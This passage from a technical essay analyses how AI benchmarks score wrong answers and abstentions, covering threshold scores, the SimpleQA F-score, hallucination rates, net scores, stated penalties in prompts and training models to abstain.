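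Scoring each claim separately would give credit for the nine, but then coverage has no obvious denominator. A model could leave out every doubtful claim and have very high accuracy on the rest, and its answer would not show what was missing. For short questions, the test fixes the number of answers in advance. For an open request, such as a summary of a patient's treatment options, the evaluator would first need a list of the claims a useful answer should contain. Ravikumar leaves abstention in long answers and in conversations as an open problem.

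Partial answers raise a different problem, because a model can choose how precise to be. Suppose it has a 50% chance of naming the year of a treaty correctly and a 90% chance of naming the right decade. If the correct year is worth 1 to a user, the correct decade 0.6, the fallback after abstaining 0.4, and a wrong answer 0, then naming the decade is worth 0.54 on average, compared with 0.50 for naming the year. But a user who needs the exact year may get nothing from the decade. If the evaluator gives full marks for any true statement, a model can score perfectly by placing every treaty in the last thousand years. Weather verifiers largely avoid this problem by defining the event before the forecast is made.

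Fallbacks also vary between users and between questions. Ravikumar argues that no single threshold suits every subject and proposes publishing scores for a range of thresholds, so developers can look up the one that fits how they weigh wrong answers against declined ones. This handles differences between users, but each score still uses the same threshold for every question.

Suppose a fallback search gives the right answer to 90% of one set of 50 questions and to 20% of another 50. One model answers only the first set and another only the second, each with 80% accuracy. If the threshold is the search's average accuracy, 0.55, both models appear to gain 0.125 per question over the whole test. If each set has its own threshold, the first model loses 0.05 and the second gains 0.30. An evaluator has to measure the fallback's accuracy on each kind of question to see that difference.

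## How AI benchmarks count unanswered questions

Few AI benchmarks state a threshold t, but every scoring rule implies something about when a model should answer. The implied threshold is the probability of being correct above which answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining. The table shows this threshold for five rules in use, on a test of N questions with R right answers and W wrong ones.

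| Score | Formula | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Cheapest way to improve the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | R/N | 0 | Guess every time |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | R/(R + W) | The current score | Answer only the surest question |
| SimpleQA F-score | 2R/(N + R + W) | Half the current score | Guess on almost everything |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | W/(N − R) | No chance is high enough | Never answer |
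| Net score | (R − W)/N | 0.5 | Withhold answers that are probably wrong |

Accuracy over all questions and the net score each set the same threshold for every model for how confident it should be before answering rather than abstaining. With the F-score and accuracy on attempted questions, the threshold depends on the model's own results, so it can differ between two models on the same test.

### Accuracy with and without the unanswered questions

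Accuracy over all questions scores both wrong answers and abstentions as zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Ravikumar finds this rule in four tests that dominate model rankings: MMLU (knowledge), HellaSwag (sentence completion), HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The first two offer four options per question, so a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average. On such a test, a model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 can expect to score 70. Compared with abstaining on those 40, guessing gives users an average of 10 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones. This is worse for anyone who would prefer an abstention to an answer with a 25% chance of being right.

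Mistakes in the answer key add to the problem. Ravikumar cites an audit by Gema and colleagues that found errors in 6.5% of MMLU's questions on average, and in 57% of those on virology. A model that declines a question because none of the options is right scores 0, while one that picks the option the key wrongly marks as correct scores 1.

The rule can also affect how models behave outside the test, because developers train models on some of the same questions. Ravikumar describes work by Yin and colleagues, who trained models on GSM8K problems. The training didn't involve tools, but they found that the models then tried more often to use software tools they didn't have. Ravikumar's explanation is that the training rewarded models for always producing a number and never for declining.

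Accuracy on attempted questions has the opposite fault of rewarding models for declining too often. Another answer raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than the average answer so far, so the required probability rises as the model drops its weaker answers. A model that answers only the question it is surest of, and gets it right, scores 100%.

### The SimpleQA F-score

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that were hard for the models of the time. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed duplicates and faulty questions to make a version with 1,000. Both versions grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and combine the two kinds of accuracy into an F-score, which is their harmonic mean:

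F = 2 / [N/R + (R + W)/R] = 2R/(N + R + W).

An extra answer with probability q of being right adds, on average, 2q to the top of this fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it raises the F-score whenever q is above F/2. Since F cannot exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, and it is lowest for the models with the lowest F-scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F-score in the 2025 results, 55.6%, and could have gained from any extra answer with more than a 28% chance of being right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 11.1% and could have gained from any with more than a 6% chance.

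Two models in those results had almost the same F-score but behaved very differently:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Accuracy on attempted questions | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.7% | 28.2% |

The formula explains what this tie means. Rearranging it gives

R − (F/2)(R + W) = (F/2)N,

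and the left side is the total gain over the fallback for a user whose threshold is F/2. Two models with the same F-score are therefore equally useful to someone with that threshold, which here is 0.14. Claude Opus 4 was better for everyone with a higher one. At t = 0.5, its threshold score was 0.03 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was −0.41.

Claude Opus 4 could probably have raised its F-score by guessing. If it had answered the 64.5% of questions it left unanswered and got one in five of them right, its F-score would have risen from 28% to 32%. It would also have given users 13 more right answers and 52 more wrong ones per 100 questions.

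Haas and colleagues report that models get nearly everything right on this test when they can use tools such as search. For a user who can search just as well, the fallback is worth almost 1, so t is also close to 1 unless searching is slow or expensive. None of the models was right on more than 56% of the questions it attempted from memory. The F-score is a reasonably good summary of what a model remembers, which the benchmark is meant to measure, but it's a poor guide to whether a user should rely on the model without searching.

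### The hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One of its measures, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right.

The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. It has the same form as the false alarm rate for rain forecasts, which counts false alarms as a share of dry days, and a model can likewise lower its rate by answering less often. But a forecast doesn't change the number of dry days, while each correct answer reduces the number of questions the hallucination rate is divided by. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100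 right and 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then answers 10 of those 30 correctly, the rate rises to 10/30, or 33%, although it has made no new mistakes.

A comparison of two recent models shows part of this effect. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). This works out to 23.8 wrong answers per 100 questions for the newer model and 22.0 for the older one. The nine-point rise in hallucination rate therefore came from fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions, together with a similar number of extra right answers.

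The hallucination rate also doesn't measure how often a model's answers are wrong. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had 81%. Yet the published accuracies, 16% and 39%, imply that Haiku was right on about 42% of the questions it answered and GPT-5 on about 44%. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it answered far fewer questions.

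Weather verifiers have separate names for these two measures. In the made-up year of rain forecasts, the false alarm rate was 15%, but 38 of the 120 rain forecasts were wrong, which gives a false alarm ratio of 32%. The ratio is more useful to someone who has just heard a forecast of rain.

A model that never answers gets the best possible hallucination rate, so a low rate may be little evidence of a model's knowledge. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%, but the model was not among the top three for accuracy or net score.

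### Net scores

Jackson and colleagues' main measure in AA-Omniscience is a net score called the Omniscience Index. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention or partly correct answer earns 0. The index is the average multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A score with threshold t deducts t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so a deduction of 1 implies t = 0.5.

Jackson and colleagues write that the index reflects a model's usefulness in practice, but they set the penalty for a wrong answer equal to the reward for a right one and don't measure how much errors harm users. For a programmer who would lose 40 minutes to a wrong command and save 10 with a right one, the penalty should be four times the reward.

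Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A model that never answered would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that no real model came close to never answering, since all of them attempted at least 42% of the questions and all but one attempted at least 65%.

The rule reasonably ranks a model that never answers fourth, because users with a threshold of 0.5 would have done better with their fallback than with the other 33 models. But its rank depends heavily on which questions the test contains. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, so a model that never answered would have gained on them by still scoring zero.

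A model that can only estimate a figure can sometimes avoid the penalty by rounding it. If the right answer is 24.8, the grader marks "25" as partly correct, which scores the same as an abstention. The rounded figure would be as good as the exact one for some users but would mislead others.

### Two current models in a different order

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, has a different leader on each of its three measures. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate. The leaderboard does not yet list Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

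Fable 5.1 has a published accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%. The other figures in the table follow from these, to within rounding.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly correct | 10% | 37% |
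| Accuracy on right and wrong answers alone | 76% | 93% |
| F-score | 72% | 72% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Threshold score × 100 at t = 0.75 | 2 | 45 |
| Threshold score × 100 at t = 0.9 | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 leads on accuracy, Carbon leads on the net score, and their F-scores are about the same. Below a threshold of about 0.35, Fable 5.1 is better for the user because the benefit of its extra right answers outweighs the harm from its extra errors. Above that threshold, Carbon is better, and its advantage grows quickly as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 0.9, a user would do better with Carbon than with the fallback, but much worse with Fable 5.1.

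Argon's hallucination rate is only 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score. With that rate and a net score of 46 or less, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may still be the best of the three for users with very high thresholds, who care more about how few errors it makes than about how many questions it leaves unanswered.

Combining two of these measures can create a new incentive not to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the firm's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, leaves out the net score. The index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that never answers earns 5 of these 15 points. A model that answers everything, with no partly correct answers, must get more than half of the questions right to beat it.

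Under this combination, Carbon scores 10.3 points and Fable 5.1 scores 8.4. If Fable 5.1 answered another five questions out of every 100 correctly, with no new errors, its total would fall to 8.2. The extra answers would add 0.5 points for accuracy, but its 22 errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly (22 of 27 instead of 22 of 32), which would subtract more than 0.6.

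### Questions that have no answer

Every question in these tests has a right answer, so whether a model should abstain depends on how likely it is to answer correctly. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets that Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, instead tests whether models decline questions that nobody could answer, for instance because necessary information is missing.

Ravikumar reports that models trained for step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse at abstaining in this benchmark, even in subjects their training had covered. Letting a model reason for longer also made it worse at abstaining, because it used the extra text to invent the missing information. The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

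The obvious score for a test with unanswerable questions is the share of them that the model declines. This works like a hit rate. A model that declines everything gets 100%, so, as with rain forecasts, an evaluator also needs a measure of false alarms, such as the share of answerable questions that the model declines. If one model declines 90% of the unanswerable questions and 60% of the answerable ones, and another declines 70% and 10%, the first has the higher hit rate, but the second is much better at telling the two kinds apart.

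Even this false alarm rate is hard to interpret, because declining an answerable question is a mistake only if the model had a good enough chance of answering it correctly. An evaluator can't judge that chance without some estimate of the answer the model withheld.

Declining unanswerable questions is also weak evidence of where a model's threshold lies. An answer to such a question cannot be right, so a user with t = 0.1 and a user with t = 0.9 both want the model to decline. They disagree when the model has, say, a 50% chance of being right, and testing such cases requires questions that have right answers.

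### Deciding what counts as an abstention

All these scores depend on a grader, usually another language model, deciding whether a reply is an answer. Models often hedge. Under the grading instructions in SimpleQA Verified, if a reply names one answer and adds that the model is unsure, the grader marks that answer right or wrong as usual. If the reply lists several candidates without choosing one, the grader marks it as not attempted, so that a model can't get credit by listing every plausible name. The grader also marks "more than 50k" as not attempted when the correct number is about 120,000.

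To find replies that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues had a grading model mark the same replies ten times, with its randomness turned up, and then read the ones whose grades varied most. Some were soft refusals. Others stated that the information did not exist, which could be either a polite way of abstaining or a false claim.

Moon measured how much such decisions can affect a score, using 1,000 replies from OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The threshold score was −0.234 when a grading model judged the content of each reply, and −0.543 when a reply counted as an abstention only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "I don't know". The change in how abstentions were identified accounts for 0.273 of the 0.309 difference. The rest is due to the second score taking its right and wrong answers from a separate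 run, in which Moon had told the model never to abstain.

The two methods disagreed on 207 replies. The grading model classified 143 of them as abstentions, but their first sentences didn't declare one. The tested model's forced answers to those questions were right only 18% of the time, so counting these replies as answers worsened the score by 2.28 points each, or 0.33 on the average score. The grading model classified the other 64 as answers, but they began with a phrase like "I'm not sure". Counting those as abstentions improved the average score by about 0.05.

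In Moon's audit of a sample of 60 replies where the two methods disagreed, the grading model matched carefully checked labels 87% of the time, against 10% for the first-sentence rule. The methods disagreed even more on replies from other models. For one experimental version of OLMo 3, the grading model counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the first-sentence rule counted 1%, a difference that Moon could not resolve.

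Instructing the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" cut disagreements to 0.4% of replies. But it also made the models abstain far more often, so the evaluator was no longer measuring the same behaviour.

Unfinished replies can also be mistaken for abstentions. Moon limited most models to 256 tokens (short pieces of text) per reply. An early version of another small model, SmolLM3, hit this limit on 99% of its replies, and the grading model marked many of them as abstentions. This version's threshold score was 0.158, better than never answering, while a later version that had learned to reply properly scored −1.083. For a reasoning version of OLMo 3, which had a higher limit, counting unfinished replies as wrong instead of as abstentions lowered the score from −0.43 to −0.94.

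Some commercial systems replace a refusal with another model's answer. When safety filters flag a message to Claude Fable 5, the system can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded this on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and included the older model's answers in Fable 5's results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the replacement answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

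The first set is a filled score with a real fallback, and it measures what a customer of the combined system receives. The second is closer to measuring what Fable 5 can do alone, though it gives no credit for questions the filters blocked. Neither shows how well Fable 5's confidence predicts its errors, because the filters block questions based on their subject, not the model's confidence.

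## Telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer

Benchmarks differ in how confident a model should be before it answers, and the model usually has no information about which threshold applies. Suppose its best answer has a 60% chance of being right. It should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.75. If the prompt contains only the question, the model may score poorly because it used the wrong threshold, even if its confidence estimate was accurate.

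Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose printing the scoring rule in the question. As Moon describes the proposal, the prompt states a threshold t, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. An answer with probability q of being right earns q on average, so answering pays when q is above t. This is the threshold score on another scale:

average points = t + (1 − t) × threshold score.

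A model that always abstains earns t on this scale instead of 0. At a threshold of 0.75, a threshold score of −0.23 becomes 0.69 points, which may look good but is less than the 0.75 a model would earn by never answering.

An earlier version of the proposal stated the points for each outcome instead. Moon notes that it gave a penalty of 2 points for a threshold of 75%, although the correct penalty for a threshold t is t/(1 − t), which is 3 here. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 67%. A model with a 70% chance of being right would therefore have had to ignore the stated threshold to maximise its expected score.

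Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to hide the scoring rule. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents and answer from them. It deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.8, but sends the products only the questions. This measures how a product behaves for customers, who are unlikely to type a scoring rule into every question. But it can't show whether a product with a low score has poor confidence estimates or just a lower threshold. Stating the rule can separate these explanations only if models can follow it.

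### Testing whether abstention follows the threshold

Moon tested this on 12 versions of small open models, from four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of post-training. Half of the 1,000 short factual questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects. Moon gave each model the rule at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. In a separate run, Moon told the models never to abstain, which revealed the answers they would otherwise have withheld.

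On 500 of the questions, Moon also tested adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". Other controls left out the rule, reworded it, or permitted "I don't know" without giving a threshold. Moon fixed the main hypotheses and tests before grading any replies.

At t = 0.75, all 12 models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining, with threshold scores from −1.08 to −0.23. A model that accurately estimated its chance of being correct and followed the rule would have averaged at least zero. The scores alone don't show whether the models estimated their chances badly, didn't follow the rule, or both.

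The line naming "I abstain" raised average abstention at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, abstention fell by 5.5 points, so the models answered more often when the penalty for a wrong answer was higher. The table includes three larger models that Moon tested in the same way.

| Model | Rule alone, t = 0.5 | Rule alone, t = 0.9 | With "I abstain", t = 0.5 | With "I abstain", t = 0.9 |
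|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small models | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B (final version) | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B (final version) | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

With the extra line, the model already abstained on 93% of questions at t = 0.5, which left little room for an increase and might explain the flat result. But its abstention rate also did not rise under the rule alone, when there was plenty of room. Four other models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the extra line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 percentage points.

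Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that compares a fixed belief about its answer with the threshold t can't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. The 12 models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one did it on 40%. Moon cautions that the stated threshold might have changed a model's beliefs, and that random variation could add some reversals.

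The wording of the prompt affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule produced 35% abstention and another produced 10%. Permitting "I don't know" with no threshold produced 55%. An evaluator who saw only the 55% figure might have concluded that the models were abstaining to avoid a high penalty.

A good score doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold either. Under the rule alone, OLMo 2 32B had a threshold score of 0.33 at t = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining. But it abstained slightly less at t = 0.9 than at t = 0.5, so its usual abstention rate probably happened to suit a threshold of 0.75.

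Moon then gave the models the probability that an answer was correct, so they did not have to estimate it themselves. On 50 questions, the prompt included the model's earlier answer and this probability, and the model had to decide whether to give the answer. If the probability was 70%, for example, the model should have given the answer at t = 0.5 and withheld it at t = 0.9. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring t, the 12 models averaged 0.04, so better confidence estimates alone would probably not have made them follow the threshold. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but its decisions about its own answers still barely changed with t, as the first table shows.

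### Why other experiments found different results

Kalai and colleagues' own test was more encouraging. According to Moon, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 none abstained enough to match the score for always abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro's threshold score fell from −0.05 to −1.50, and Claude Opus 4.5's from −0.20 to −1.01.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models went on answering almost every question as the stated penalty for a wrong answer rose, and that their stated confidence hardly changed. The penalties ranged from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining. At a penalty of 100, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 99%. The models included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2,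 and the questions ranged from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a clear rise in abstention when they told four models, including GPT-4o, to use a higher confidence threshold for answering. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to ask a better-informed system. The prompt gave a threshold between 0 and 100% and told the model to estimate its chance of being right, without writing it down, and to choose the fifth option if the estimate was below the threshold.

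However, GPT-4o did not follow the instruction exactly. Moon reports that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should have answered every question. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at an instructed threshold of just 46%.

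Model size may explain part of the disagreement, but it can't explain all of it. Kalai and colleagues tested frontier models much larger than most of Moon's, and in three model families that Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But when Wang and colleagues gave the same kind of prompt to Gemma 3n, a small model, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger one, neither adapted to the penalty.

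Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention as a numbered option, which may have helped their models by making abstaining as easy as choosing an answer. Moon's "I abstain" line also made abstaining easy, but the models in that study abstained on nearly every question. A clear way to abstain seems necessary for a model to follow a threshold, but it isn't sufficient.

The wording of the instructions probably matters too. Wang and colleagues gave only the points, so a model had to work out the threshold, whereas Kumaran and colleagues set out the steps of the decision. Even their prompt didn't work for every model, because with the version written for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. Some wording can therefore make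 Gemma respond to the threshold, but an evaluator who tried only one prompt might have concluded that it couldn't.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) used prompts that stated the payoffs, asked for the model's confidence and advised it to be truthful and humble. These prompts reduced the share of wrong answers among the answers the models gave. Moon reports that the models were much more sensitive to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Abstention did not rise with t, even though t is the reward for abstaining under Kalai and colleagues' rule. Moon's explanation is that models respond more to whether abstaining earns anything than to how much it earns.

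To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to give small and frontier models the same questions under each wording. The strongest models in these experiments were about a year old by late 2026, so newer ones may follow thresholds better.

Kumaran and colleagues found good evidence that models use an internal confidence signal when they abstain. When they altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B to lower its confidence, it abstained 66.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% when they raised its confidence. A model can therefore have a useful confidence signal and still fail to compare it with the user's threshold.

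### Applying the threshold outside the model

An evaluator can instead ask the model for an answer and a confidence without showing it t, and have a separate program release the answer only if the confidence is above t. Coverage then can't rise as t rises, because every answer with a confidence above 0.9 also has a confidence above 0.5. A single run gives results for every threshold, whereas telling the model the rule requires a new run for each one.

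Wang and colleagues applied such a threshold to the confidences models stated on Humanity's Last Exam. Averaged over penalties of 10 points or more, and adjusted for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, so never answering would have scored higher. The stated confidences were far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's, for example, averaged 91%, with an average calibration error of 84 percentage points.

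Moon therefore recalibrated the confidences first, using questions with known answers. Moon asked each model in a new chat whether its earlier answer was correct, and took the probability it gave to "True" as the raw confidence. The table compares this external threshold with the models' own decisions under the "I abstain" line. The gain is again the average improvement over the fallback, and the last column gives the gain from releasing every correct answer and no wrong ones.

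| t | Coverage, own decisions | Coverage, external threshold | Gain, own decisions | Gain, external threshold | Gain, perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The external threshold was clearly better than the models' own decisions at t = 0.5, where it achieved 39% of the possible gain. At 0.75 it achieved only 10%, and chance could explain its advantage. When Moon compared the two methods at equal coverage, the external threshold did not clearly choose better answers, so its advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more questions.

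These results also depend on recalibrating with suitable questions. Moon had used other questions from the same two datasets. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA at t = 0.75, the external threshold released 29% of the answers and had a gain of −0.066. These figures imply that only about 52% of the released answers were right, although the threshold was supposed to release only answers with more than a 75% chance of being right. Recalibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made the filter too cautious, but its gain stayed positive.

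Recalibration doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, so the failure on PopQA came from putting the cut-off in the wrong place. At the same raw confidence, a TriviaQA answer was more likely to be right than a PopQA answer. Terven and colleagues' trained filter had a similar problem on a second set of questions. It ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original filter did on those questions, but its gain was no longer positive.

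An evaluator may not need many labelled questions if they resemble the real ones. For OLMo 3 at t = 0.75, Moon's external threshold scored −0.89 without recalibration, −0.04 with 100 labelled questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.04 with 2,540.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train the model to decide when to answer by rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones. This can go wrong if answering loses points on average. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the threshold is 0.75, so a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Its average score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while abstaining scores 0. If the model can't yet tell its right answers from its wrong ones, training makes it abstain more often on all questions.

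*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how this can end in constant abstention. A simplified case with one question shows why the model may not recover. Let a be the probability that it answers and g the average reward for answering. Its expected reward is ag, and training changes the log-odds of answering, log[a/(1 − a)], in proportion to

a(1 − a)g.

This is 0.25g when a is 0.5, but about 0.001g when a is 0.001. In the second case, the model answers so rarely that training almost never shows when an answer would have been right.

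Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the same simplified case, the strength of its pull back towards that behaviour is a(1 − a) times the change in the log-odds. For a model that began at a = 0.5, the pull is 0.20 when a has fallen to 0.1 but only 0.007 when a has fallen to 0.001, so it also fades as the model approaches constant abstention. The paper finds that a penalty on changes to the model's internal weights would resist the collapse more strongly.

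A model that always answers has the opposite problem. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by having it produce several replies to a question and comparing each reply's reward with the average of the others. A correct answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one −t, where t is the threshold. If every reply is an answer, t lowers all the rewards equally and doesn't affect the comparison. The model can therefore learn directly what the threshold means only from sets of replies that include both answers and abstentions.

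Terven and colleagues had mixed results from twelve training runs. Before training, the model's average gain on TriviaQA was −0.141 at two thresholds not used in training, 0.65 and 0.85. Afterwards, the averages for the four versions of the method were between −0.027 and 0.009. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only 2.0 percentage points when the training reward had used the stated threshold, and by 2.2 points in a control whose reward always used 0.75. The separate trained filter had an average gain of 0.042. The researchers don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning, because they had only three runs of each version and the results varied widely.

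Researchers disagree about whether developers can control coverage by changing the training reward. Zhang and colleagues found little effect in most settings, and a lower reward for abstaining did not always make the model answer more. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward gave direct and effective control over the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. Even if this works, a developer has to train a new model for each reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) offers some support for training separate models. Moon reports that models trained for a single penalty beat an external threshold when penalties were high, while one model trained to adapt to different penalties responded weakly.

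Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to follow the stated threshold by giving it examples of when to answer and when to abstain. The examples came from the model's own recalibrated confidence. One version's examples used thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another's used 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table gives the share of questions each version answered.

| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External threshold |
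|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers, and it answered almost none at 0.75. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, but at 0.75 the model still did no better than always abstaining. Both versions' behavior also depended on the exact prompt. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" at t = 0.75 raised coverage to about 93%.

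The same method worked better on another model. Qwen2.5-7B's threshold score at 0.75 rose from −0.05 to 0.09 after training on two thresholds, although Moon ran this test only once. Declining every question can sometimes be the right result, too. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, the trained OLMo 3 declined all 300 questions from SimpleQA Verified. The original model had correctly answered only about 6% of a 200-question sample from the same set.

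Another option is to train the model's stated confidence and apply the threshold separately. Moon tried this on OLMo 3, but two of the three resulting versions gave a confidence of 29% for about 99% of their answers, so a threshold of 75% would reject nearly everything. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) addresses this lack of variation by comparing confidences across questions. The method sorts a batch of answers by confidence and finds the cut-off that releases as many as possible while keeping their error rate within a limit. It rewards the model for placing correct answers above the cut-off and wrong ones below it, repeats this for several limits, and adds a reward for using varied confidences.

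Small differences between high confidence scores matter when users tolerate few errors. If a model states 0.95 for its 100 most confident answers and 10 are wrong, a cut-off must release all 100 or none of them, so it can't release any while keeping errors below 5%. On mathematics questions, the share of answers a user could accept at a 5% error rate rose from 0.8% with training based on the Brier score to 42.4% with Rodriguez and Rohrbach's method. Accuracy stayed at 73.1%. A model they trained on HotpotQA also improved on other kinds of questions, from 12.3% to 23.6%.

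These figures use the best cut-off for the test questions, which a user would not know in advance. The new confidences may also need recalibrating before anyone compares them with t. The reward for being on the correct side of a fixed cut-off is not a proper score, because an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns the most, on average, when its stated confidence is 100%.

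## An evaluation procedure that does not reward silence

Many models barely respond to a stated penalty, so an evaluator can learn more by recording what a system does and applying users' thresholds afterwards. The procedure proposed below does this by combining existing tools, though nobody has yet tried all of them together.

1. Fix the question set, the grading rules and the analysis before testing any system.
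2. Name the fallback, measure how often it gives the right answer, and choose the range of thresholds t that users plausibly have.
3. Run each system as users would meet it. For every question, record whether it answered, what it answered and how confident it was.
4. In a separate run, tell the system to answer everything, including the questions it withheld.
5. Calculate the threshold score from the first run, counting every question.
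6. Report the average across the range of t, with intervals, next to coverage, reliability and resolution. Add a row for a system that never answers.

Ravikumar and Moon have already published parts of this procedure. Ravikumar proposes four changes to benchmarks: scoring right, wrong and declined answers as three separate outcomes, reporting abstention rates next to accuracy, identifying the kinds of question on which a model ought to abstain, and publishing calibration figures. Ravikumar would also rank models by their average reward at a declared threshold, but only after introducing the new measures alongside the old ones. Moon's experiments had a fixed analysis plan, a forced run and intervals. Neither derives the threshold t from a measured fallback, and Ravikumar's proposals don't include a forced run.

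### Before and during the test

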